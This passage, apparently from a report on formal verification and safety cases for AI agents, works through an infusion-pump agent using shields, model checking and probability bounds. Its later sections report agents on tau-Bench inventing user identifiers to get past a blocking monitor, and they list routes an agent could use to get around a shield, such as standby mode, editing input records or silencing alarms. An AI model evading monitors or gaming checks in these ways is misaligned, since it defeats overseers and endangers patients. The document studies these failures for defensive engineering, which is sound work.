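The review demonstrates both kinds of shield on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a grid of cells. In the first test, a second drone could try to collide with it. The agent with an absolute shield never violated the safety rule, even during training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many violations.

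In the second test, wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. The unshielded agent learned to fly through a narrow gap between buildings, while a shield that allowed no risk forced the agent to take a long route around them. Shields with risk thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps let the drone fly through the gap but kept it slightly further from the walls. Agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than the other two.

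When developers train an agent with a shield that replaces actions, the training software should credit the outcome to the replacement action. If the infusion agent orders a forbidden dose, the shield substitutes a safe one and the patient does well, crediting the original order may reinforce the forbidden dose.

The time to compute an absolute shield is proportional to the size of the model, which grows very quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with ten values each produce ten billion states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. Engineers can often leave out variables that do not affect safety. The infusion shield must track the drug level but not the patient's name or the number of alarms closed, though the agent may use all three.

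### Calculating the risk of a trained policy

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an agent is to cause a failure in a given world model, without changing what the agent does, as a shield would. For example, suppose the unshielded infusion agent orders the risky dose with probability 0.001 whenever L + q = 8. Its risk is about 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per step, or at most about 10⁻⁴ per infusion. That would be far too high for the hospital, but a tester would need about 30,000 failure-free infusions to establish the same bound.

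The calculation is easy when there are few states, but real sensor readings vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduces a method for this called MOSAIC, which groups similar states into boxes and uses branch and bound to split each box until the network chooses the same action everywhere inside it. The resulting model includes which boxes the system can move to and with what probability. A box may contain both safer and riskier states, so MOSAIC assumes the worst within each one, which gives an upper limit on the true failure probability.

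MOSAIC was tested on networks with three layers of 64 units that balanced a pendulum or a pole on a cart. A fault in the environment executed an action twice with a probability of 20 per cent. For the pendulum, MOSAIC needed up to about 225,000 boxes and 50 minutes to cover seven time steps. It found regions of starting positions from which the controller could not fail within those seven steps, and splitting the boxes further revealed more such regions.

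Seven steps is short compared with the controllers' training episodes, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, or with an infusion, which takes 1,000 actions. The method also requires an exact model of how the system moves and the probability of each fault, which are much easier to specify for a pendulum than for a patient.

MOSAIC assumes that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The network may give an action a probability of 5 per cent in one state and 40 per cent in another state in the same box, so the model stores a range for each probability and the checker uses the worst values.

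*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checks a trained policy by reading its action probabilities in each state and including every action with a probability above zero. Because the method doesn't analyse the network itself, it has no fixed limit on the number of time steps, and the size of the network matters much less. But it needs a model with separate states, and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can reach a very large number of them. For the infusion agent, this method would suit a model of alarms and pump faults better than a detailed model of the patient's blood.

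### Barrier certificates

Engineers can sometimes prove safety without listing the states. A barrier certificate is a function that is at least zero in a set of safe states and that the system's own behaviour can never push below zero. In the infusion example, one such function is

B = 8 − L − q.

After a step, B becomes B + c − a. The shield allows a dose only if a ≤ B, so the new value is at least c, which is never negative. Since q is never negative either, B ≥ 0 means that L is at most 8. This argument proves the shield safe for any number of steps, and it would also work with a limit of 8 million.

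Finding such a function usually requires knowing how the system changes from one step to the next. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) instead estimates barrier certificates from sampled episodes. The method fits two certificates, one that tolerates a smaller probability of violation and one that tolerates a larger one, each with a stated confidence. States between the two boundaries are those whose safety is uncertain. A generative network then produces more of these states for the agent to train on. Prashant and Easwaran report that, in tests on standard simulated control tasks, this tightened the bounds much more effectively than adding random disturbances or random exploration.

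The certificate's guarantee resembles a test result more than a proof. It depends on every starting state being safe and on the sampled episodes representing those in use. Distribution shift and evaluation awareness could make those episodes unrepresentative. The certificate also doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for rare failures. But unlike a single failure rate, it shows where the agent is likely to be unsafe.

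### Shields that adapt to new measurements

A shield based on worst-case assumptions may be too cautious for most patients. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that become less restrictive as the agent learns about its environment.

Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. At position x and speed v, the shield lets it accelerate at rate A for a control period T only if

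x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

where B is the rate at which the brakes slow the train. The first three terms give its position after accelerating, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

For example, a train travelling at 20 metres per second, with A = 1 and a control period of one second, would need 241 metres if its brakes were certain to achieve B = 1. If they might achieve only 0.5, the shield must require about 462 metres. If measurements during the journey then show that the brakes achieve at least 0.9, the requirement falls to about 266 metres, and the train can safely accelerate much closer to the stopping point.

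Engineers prove the rule once, before the journey, for every value of the unknown quantity that the model allows. The shield then inserts the best current bound into the rule while the train is running. Feng and colleagues require that a tighter bound never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, so learning more cannot leave the train unable to stop. Their language also generates the conditions engineers must prove to show that each update of the bounds is sound. Feng and colleagues applied the framework to four case studies.

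The final guarantee is probabilistic, because noisy measurements can support a wrong bound by chance. It also depends on a known level of noise and on the form of the model, such as a linear relation between ordered and actual acceleration. An infusion shield could adapt in the same way by measuring how quickly each patient clears the drug. If the hospital knew that a patient never went two steps in a row without clearing a unit, the dose at L = 8 and q = 0 would be completely safe. But blood tests could support such a claim only with limited confidence, and a patient's kidneys can fail during the infusion.

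When nobody can write down a model of the environment, an agent can learn one. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Before each action, the shield simulates several possible futures in this model. If too many of them break the safety rule, a separately trained backup policy takes over.

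In simulated robot tasks, this led to far fewer violations than other safe-learning methods. In the basic version, however, the main policy could keep steering towards a hazard while the backup kept stopping it. Goodall and Belardinelli reduced this problem by also penalising the main policy for unsafe behaviour.

They acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of a classical shield, because both the model and the backup policy are learned and the shield only samples possible futures. By the rule of three, even a limit of 10⁻³ on the probability of a violation would require about 3,000 simulated futures without a violation before each action, and that limit would still apply to the learned model, not the patient.

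### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems in general, in a paper called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They describe a system with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, in a form that others can check.

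The infusion shield is a very small example. Its world model is the formula for the next drug level, its specification is that the level never exceeds 8, and the calculation of dangerous states serves as the verifier.

A safety guarantee can allow some risk. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, and a proven upper limit on the probability of harm qualifies. An example would be a proof that the infusion agent causes an overdose in at most one infusion in ten million. Such a limit has no confidence level because it is derived from the probabilities in the world model, not estimated from a sample. The safety case has to account separately for any doubt about those probabilities.

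Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at its launch. It aimed to combine world models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme was based partly on the idea that AI systems could do much of the work of writing models and proofs, which takes experts a long time. Developers would not have to trust the system that wrote a proof, because a small, separate program can check each step.

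A proof checker cannot verify that the specification describes what people want. The hospital can express its requirements as limits on a drug level and a rule about flow, and clinicians can read them and object. For an agent that gives patients medical advice, somebody would have to define harmful advice mathematically, and the world model would have to predict what patients do after reading the agent's advice.

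## What a formal guarantee depends on

The shield in the last section keeps the drug level at or below 8 in a model of the patient. Before relying on it for real patients, the hospital has to ask whether the model matches those patients, whether the specification captures what the clinicians meant, and whether every relevant action passes through the part that engineers proved safe. A proof checker cannot answer these questions because it tests only whether the proof is valid.

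### Does the world model match the world?

The probabilistic shield allowed one more unit at L = 8 because the calculated risk was 10⁻⁴, below its threshold of 10⁻³. An overdose takes two clearance failures in a row, and the calculation used an assumed failure rate of 1 step in 100.

Suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and clearance is absent with probability 0.3 per step. The risk of the same dose is now

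0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,

which is 900 times the calculated figure and 90 times the threshold. The shield still allows the dose because it still uses 0.01. Every step of the proof remains valid, but the proof is about a different patient.

A risk budget for the whole infusion fails in the same way. A budget of 10⁻³ allows ten such doses, each with a calculated risk of 10⁻⁴. If the agent orders all ten for this patient, the chance of an overdose is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61 per cent.

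The absolute shield would have protected the patient, because it assumes that the body might clear nothing at any step. It makes fewer assumptions that can turn out wrong, but it still assumes, for example, that the drug enters the blood only through this pump and that the shield knows the current level. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar case, in which a shield keeps an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the infusion agent's estimate of the drug level can be one unit too low, the engineers have to set the shield's limit at 7 to keep the true level from exceeding 8.

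Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An infusion has 1,000 steps, so to guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ in this way, the hospital would need ε to be at most 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of three, the hospital would need 30 billion steps without a model error to show this from observation alone. That is 30 million infusions, the same number it would need to test the agent directly.

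The formula is pessimistic because many model errors do no harm. Still, it shows that a proof saves testing when engineers have other reasons to trust the model, such as the mechanics of a pump, or can use the same model for many versions of the agent. If the model's probabilities come only from data on similar patients, they have the same sampling limits as any other measured rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's assumptions while the system runs. If the pump could measure clearance, monitoring would quickly reveal the failing kidneys. A patient with failing kidneys would miss about three steps in ten, whereas a patient who fitted the model would miss three or more in only about one of every 9,000 ten-step periods. But the risky dose may come before the tenth step.

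### How training exploits a wrong model

An error in a world model may do little harm if the agent rarely encounters it. But training an agent in the model favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward there, even if it works only because the model is wrong.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this precisely. Let J be a policy's average total reward. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

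J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_world(π) < J_world(π′).

Suppose the infusion agent earns 1 point for the extra unit of drug and loses 1,000 for an overdose. In the model, ordering the risky dose earns 1 − 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.9 points on average, and withholding it earns 0. For the patient with failing kidneys, ordering it earns an average of 1 − 1,000 × 0.09 = −89 points. Training in the model therefore favours a dose that the agent should withhold from this patient.

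The paper's main theorem is that such a pair of policies almost always exists. Like Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards, it applies if training can shift every action probability slightly in either direction. An imperfect model then cannot be exploited only if all the policies rank in the same order in the model and in the world, or if they all earn the same reward in one of the two. The theorem needs a different proof from the one for rewards because average reward does not depend linearly on the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the small policy changes that raise average reward in the model with those that raise it in the world. If some change raises one average and lowers the other, the policies before and after it form an exploiting pair. If no policy allows such a change, the two rankings are identical.

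Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of all such policies. It also holds for the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in each situation. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies is not reliably safe either. A useful unhackable proxy reward exists for almost any finite list, but the paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models.

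A weaker guarantee is possible if the designer ignores small disagreements. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's and the world's probabilities for what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model and the world never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions, provided that

planning horizon < √(ε/δ).

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, a policy can earn at most 1,000 points. To keep disagreements below one point, δ has to be below about one in a million. The model with healthy kidneys differs from the real patient by 0.29. Even a one-point limit could miss rare disasters, because it only limits an average.

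These results are compatible with the proof for the absolute shield, because they concern rankings by average reward under one fixed model, while the proof covers every sequence of clearances the body could produce. The limit holds if the model allows for the real patient's behaviour, however the model ranks policies. The hospital can therefore train its agent in a realistic simulator but should base the safety limit on a model that allows for worse behaviour than engineers expect. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that can see the full state, so it does not directly cover a patient whose drug level varies continuously and must be estimated.

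### Does the specification say what people meant?

The alarm rule requires flow to resume before the agent silences a blocked-line alarm. Suppose the engineers define "flow" as fluid moving through the pump. If the needle has slipped out of the vein, fluid moves through the pump and into the bed. The agent can then silence the alarm without breaking the rule, and the patient gets no drug. The clinicians meant flow into the patient, which the pump may not be able to measure.

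A specification can also be too weak because it leaves out something obvious. An agent that never silences any alarm satisfies the rule, and so does one that never treats a patient. Engineers can look for such gaps by asking clinicians to describe specific acceptable and unacceptable episodes, then checking whether the rule classifies them correctly. This can reveal errors, but it cannot show that none remain.

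Language models could write formal rules from plain-language requirements, which would save experts a lot of time. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking the behaviour of agents built on language models, and identified this translation as the main bottleneck. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best model trained specially for the task got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time.

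GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. The benchmark also tests planning problems rather than safety rules. But the gap between valid form and correct meaning suggests that checking only whether a rule compiles is not enough. If an agent satisfies a wrong rule, the verifier reports no violation, and that report is worse than none if it makes people less careful.

Clinicians would still need to check the rules even if the translator were much better. If it got each rule right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, a set of 20 rules would be entirely correct only 36 per cent of the time. People can read every rule for the infusion agent, which needs perhaps a dozen, but that would be much harder for an agent with access to a whole hospital's computer systems.

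### Does every action pass through the proved part?

A shield covers only the commands that reach it. It might stop the infusion agent from silencing an untreated alarm but not from raising the pressure at which the alarm sounds, switching the pump to standby or recording the blockage as a sensor fault. Each of these would keep the pump quiet while the patient received no drug. If the agent used one of these routes in one infusion in 10,000, its failure rate would be 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the hospital's target, even if the proof about the silence command were perfect.

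Engineers therefore have to list every command the agent can send and every other way it can affect the pump, and route them all through the shield or remove them. They also have to consider people and other machines. For example, a nurse who injects two units by hand can raise the level above 8 without sending a command through the shield.

The shield's inputs need the same attention. If the shield calculates the maximum dose from the patient's weight, and the agent can edit that weight in the patient's record, the agent can obtain a larger dose without breaking any rule. Something similar happened in one of the surveyed studies, which tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which agents use software tools under written policies. A monitor intercepted up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings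 the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked a direct attempt, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check, and kept trying new ones when the monitor blocked those too.

Dantas and colleagues suggest an explanation, which nobody has tested. A refusal puts the agent in a situation that was rare in its training, so it makes more mistakes, which lead to still less familiar situations. Whatever the cause, blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes the task safely. In the hospital, an agent that keeps ordering forbidden doses while the shield refuses them is not treating the patient. The shield needs a fallback, such as calling a nurse after the second refusal.

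Blocking does not always have this effect. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, makes the model replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. In tests on retail and airline tasks, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task success rate rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. However, Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems and found that six did not check whether the agent's credentials were genuine, while Agent-C did so only partly.

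Most of these systems' guarantees also cover only one or a few steps ahead. According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while an infusion takes 1,000. The infusion shield avoids this limit because its model is tiny and the same argument works at every step. An agent that plans as it goes and uses many software tools has no such simple model. The tool AgentProof can check workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if developers have fixed the workflow in advance.

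The survey's figures are provisional. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest of four certainty grades, including the claims about translation accuracy and τ-Bench, which each rest on a single benchmark. When they later repeated their search as a check, they found eleven relevant papers missing from the review, ten of which had been available at the time of the original search. The percentages may change a lot, but the agents' attempts to get round the monitor are a concrete reason to check every route.

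Finally, the hospital has to check that the pump on the ward matches the one described in the proof. A technician may have installed a different software version, or the shield may stop running while the pump continues. The simplest protection is to wire the pump to accept only commands the shield has approved, but the hospital then needs a safe response if the shield crashes during an infusion.

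### The dispute over general agents

These difficulties are manageable for a pump, but people disagree about whether anyone can overcome them for agents that act in the wider world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees against the most important AI threats.

Dickson's basic objection is that a proof is about symbols, and engineers have no complete symbolic description of the physical world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the software would not fail because of certain internal flaws, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect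 verification of the code would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

Dickson expects the modelling problem to be much worse for living things. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a synthesised DNA sequence is harmful. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise describes the biology needed as far beyond current science. He favours using AI to write verified software but does not regard this as a substitute for AI safety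 work.

Defenders reply that this criticism targets a stronger claim than theirs. Agustín Martínez Suñé told Dickson that the aim is a quantified bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly includes probabilistic bounds in its definition of a guaranteed safe system. Max Tegmark, one of its co-authors, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids selling drugs without them. Martínez Suñé adds that the goal is a useful standard for judging current methods even if its most ambitious form is impossible.

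Another commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a narrower guarantee requires modelling far less biology. Engineers could try to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens, without predicting what every possible sequence does to a body. Similarly, the absolute shield limits a drug level without simulating a kidney. A proof can leave out most of the world if the rule is narrow and the model assumes the worst case for everything it omits.

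The correction about zero failure is fair, but it does not address Dickson's main point. A probability bound derived from a model depends on the model's probabilities, as the case of the patient with failing kidneys shows. Engineers can raise the bound to cover their doubts, but a bound of 50 per cent on the chance of severe harm would be useless to a hospital, even if it were true. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether bounds for general agents can be both true and low enough to act on. Nobody has yet produced such a bound for an agent that works freely among people.

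Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier takes into account, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. The resulting bound better reflects the model's uncertainty but may be too weak to act on.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write down a model, and an equally good reason to write down the assumption that test episodes resemble real ones. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and a formal proof may lead people to trust them more than they should.

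Their third reply is that an AI system could be dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably only in a world that can be modelled accurately. This is less convincing, because an agent that wants to cause harm needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the agent might do. An agent can also do severe harm by accident, without predicting anything correctly.

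### Properties that engineers can and cannot specify

Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing specifications for automatic controllers is routine. Their examples include avoiding collisions, keeping a physical system within a safe region, and checking the software in medical devices. They consider it much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, partly because people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the system believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs.

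A useful test is whether two competent people with a complete record of an episode would always agree on whether the agent broke the rule. If they would, engineers can probably write the rule formally. For the infusion agent, the test gives these results:

| Property | Can engineers specify it now? | What a proof would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The drug level never exceeds 8 | Yes | The model of doses and clearance, and the estimate of the level |
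| The agent never changes an alarm limit without a nurse's permission | Yes | Control of every route to the setting, and genuine credentials |
| The agent calls a nurse within two minutes of a blocked line | Yes | A sensor that detects the blockage, and a working call system |
| Every dose the agent reports matches the pump's log | Yes | An accurate log |
| The agent never misleads a nurse | No | An agreed definition of misleading, and a model of what the nurse will infer |
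| The agent shows good judgement about when to wake a doctor | No | An agreed definition of good judgement |

Engineers can specify that an agent must report doses accurately, but this is only a small part of honesty. They cannot yet specify honesty in general, because an agent can mislead a nurse with true statements, for example by reporting a normal dose without mentioning that the line was blocked for an hour. They could require the agent to report every blockage and add a rule for each further omission they think of, but the rules would not cover omissions that nobody anticipated.

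Good judgement is harder still, because it has to handle cases that the rules do not cover. The hospital can rely on it less. For instance, a fixed rule could require the agent to wake a doctor whenever blood pressure falls below a set value, leaving the agent to decide only in milder cases. Engineers could then prove that the agent follows the rule, but the hospital would need test evidence for the remaining decisions.

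## Combining test evidence and proof in one argument

After 30,000 test infusions without a failure, the hospital can claim that its agent silences an untreated alarm in at most one infusion in 10,000, which is 1,000 times its target rate. A shield would block the command to silence the alarm, but engineers may have used a wrong model or rule to prove the shield safe. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, so the safety case needs a sound way to combine them.

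### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

British engineers faced a similar problem at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where two separate systems could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to be shut down). The other was hard-wired and so simple that its designers might have claimed it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how reliable such a pair is.

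They call a channel perfect if it never commits the critical failure, however long it operates. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and r the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If either channel can keep the system safe, then

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p × r.

Multiplying the complex channel's probability of failing on a given demand by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect is valid because imperfection is a property of the simple channel's whole design. Knowing that this design has a flaw somewhere does not make the complex channel more likely to fail on that demand.

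Two ordinary channels, like copies of one agent, tend to fail together because some demands are harder than others. This happens even if different teams build them, so multiplying their failure rates is not a valid way to get the chance that both fail. The two-channel result avoids this problem by making the worst-case assumption that the simple channel, if imperfect, fails every time the complex one does.

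For the infusion agent, a demand is one infusion, the agent is the complex channel and the shield is the simple one. If the agent tries to silence an untreated alarm in at most 10⁻⁴ of infusions, and the shield is imperfect with probability 10⁻³, the bound is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷,

which is exactly the hospital's target.

This average of one severe event in ten years combines two possibilities rather than describing a steady rate. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the shield is perfect and no such event ever happens, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is imperfect and up to 100 happen every year. Ten hospital groups with the same shield would either all be safe or all be exposed. The board should know that it is accepting a small chance of a disastrous first month.

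### What could justify a probability of 10⁻³

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of r between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Evidence for such a value would include a formal specification that experts trust, a machine-checked proof that the shield's code meets it, and tests without a failure. A single test failure would show that the shield is imperfect, and its developers would then have to replace it rather than just adjust r.

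The operating experience of similar earlier systems could also help, as *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes. However, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, if a developer's n earlier shields were all perfect, the next one has a probability of 1/(n + 2) of being imperfect. Reducing that probability to 10⁻³ would take 998 perfect shields, and years of service without a failure would not prove that any of them was perfect. The hospital's figure would therefore rest mostly on expert judgement of the proof and its assumptions.

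If the experts accept only a weaker figure, more testing of the agent can make up the difference:

| Probability that the shield is imperfect | Agent's failure rate needed for 10⁻⁷ | Clean test infusions at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

Even a modest claim for the shield greatly reduces the testing needed. Aviation guidelines suggest a similar trade-off, in which a system can reach the highest assurance level with a main channel two levels lower if its monitor meets the highest level.

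### What the shield has to cover

Both numbers must refer to the same failure. The dose shield limits the drug level but doesn't stop the agent from silencing an alarm. If it is the only shield on the pump, r is 1 for silenced alarms and the bound stays at 10⁻⁴. The hospital also needs the alarm shield, with its own proof and r.

The 10⁻³ must also include the chance that engineers missed a way around the alarm shield, such as switching the pump to standby, or defined "flow" wrongly. Either mistake makes the shield imperfect, even if its proof is valid.

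A backup failed in this way in 2005. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case, such as a safe distribution of fuel among the tanks. For the hospital, a monitor would check that the drug reaches the patient.

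Anything the agent and the shield share needs its own term in the calculation. Suppose both rely on one flow sensor, which sticks at "flowing" in one infusion in 10,000, and a line carrying a critical drug blocks in one infusion in 100. If these faults are independent, both occur in one infusion in a million, ten times the target. In those infusions, the agent could silence the alarm and the shield would allow it. A second sensor of a different type would reduce this risk far more than further work on the proof.

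Unlike in the nuclear example, training can teach a learned agent to exploit a gap in the shield. If developers train the agent with the shield in place, silencing alarms through the gap may earn reward and so become more common. An imperfect shield then makes the agent more likely to fail, so the step that allows multiplication no longer holds. The bound can still be valid if p is the measured rate for the finished, frozen agent and the tests would detect a failure through the gap. Checking whether the patient received the drug would detect such a failure, but only counting the commands the shield refused would not.

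The shield can also do harm by blocking a safe action. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor flagged the aircraft's rapid rolling as physically implausible. The monitor treated this as an electronics fault and triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank. A dose shield that wrongly withholds a blood pressure drug could kill the patient. The agent's good test record doesn't reduce this risk, because the shield alone causes the failure, so the hospital has to test the shield separately for wrongful blocking. If the probability that the shield has such a flaw is 10⁻³, and a flawed shield would wrongly block at most 10⁻⁴ of infusions, the product is again 10⁻⁷.

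### When the inputs are uncertain

The agent's 10⁻⁴ is a 95 per cent bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) extended the two-channel analysis in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, and Littlewood and Rushby quote their rule for such bounds, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the hospital is 95 per cent confident in 10⁻⁴ for the agent and 95 per cent confident in 10⁻³ for the shield, it can be 90 per cent confident in 10⁻⁷ for the pair. This doesn't limit the average failure rate to 10⁻⁷, because the remaining 10 per cent doubt includes the possibility that the rate is much higher.

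To calculate an average, the hospital needs the mean value of p under its beliefs. If it considered every failure rate equally plausible before testing, this mean is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ after 30,000 infusions without a failure, which is lower than the bound. But an assessor may be willing to say only that p is at most 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that p is higher by an unspecified amount.

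Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated the worst case. If an assessor has a doubt of x that the failure rate is at most p, the worst possibility is that the rate is exactly p if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The probability of failure is then at most

x + (1 − x)p.

The same formula applies if x is the probability that a key assumption is false. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its tests do not resemble actual use. With p = 10⁻⁴, the worst-case probability of failure is 1.0099 per cent. Running 30 million clean tests instead of 30,000 reduces p to 10⁻⁷, but lowers the worst-case probability only to 1.00001 per cent.

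To support a target this way, both the claim and the doubt must be smaller than the target. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an assessor who needs 10⁻³ and has evidence for 10⁻⁴ must be 99.91 per cent confident in that evidence. For the hospital's 10⁻⁷, with evidence for 10⁻⁸, the assessor must be 99.999991 per cent confident. Bloomfield and colleagues think that real experts are unlikely to claim even 99.999 per cent, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

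Doubt raises the average failure rate even without the worst-case assumption, because the rate can't be below zero but can be far higher than expected. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure rate of a nuclear safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high rate. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that it met SIL 2 or better, but the average failure rate from their judgments was 0.01 per demand, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

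The hospital can improve on the worst case by limiting the damage if its assumption is false. Only one infusion in 20 carries a critical drug, so even an agent that silenced every alarm would cause a severe event in at most 5 per cent of infusions. With a 1 per cent doubt about the tests, the bound for the agent alone is

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴.

The shield brings this down to 6 × 10⁻⁷, still six times the target. To reach 10⁻⁷, the hospital could gather evidence that the probability of the shield being imperfect is at most one in 6,000, or show that a mismatch between tests and use would do much less damage. A shadow trial on the wards could support the second argument.

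This calculation still assumes that doubts about the agent and the shield are unrelated. If the same team misunderstood what clinicians needed, it may have built the mistake into both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels, so that the bound becomes

C + p × r.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value, but that alone is a hundred times the hospital's target. British assessors often refuse to accept claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, for much the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby say this could mean either that people should be sceptical of more ambitious claims or that this treatment of common causes is too crude. They are more optimistic about a simple monitor that checks a different kind of property from the one the main channel deals with, because careful design can then make the shared term small. The hospital would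 have to show that its design achieved this, and using two sensors would not be enough if both shields relied on the same misunderstanding of a patient's needs.

### Recording doubts in the safety case

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and challenging safety cases. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence in a case from four perspectives: whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it survives deliberate challenge, and what risks remain.

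The method breaks a case into small steps. Each has a parent claim, the subclaims that support it, and often a sideclaim stating the conditions under which the step is valid. For the infusion agent, one step might be:

- **Measured result:** the agent completed 30,000 simulated infusions without silencing an untreated alarm.
- **Useful claim:** the agent silences an untreated alarm in at most 10⁻⁴ of infusions on the wards.
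- **Sideclaim:** the simulated infusions resemble those on the wards.

Confidence in the useful claim equals its probability given the measured result, multiplied by confidence in the sideclaim. If these are 95 and 99 per cent, confidence in the useful claim is about 94 per cent. The 1 per cent doubt about the tests enters the argument through the sideclaim, where a reader can see it.

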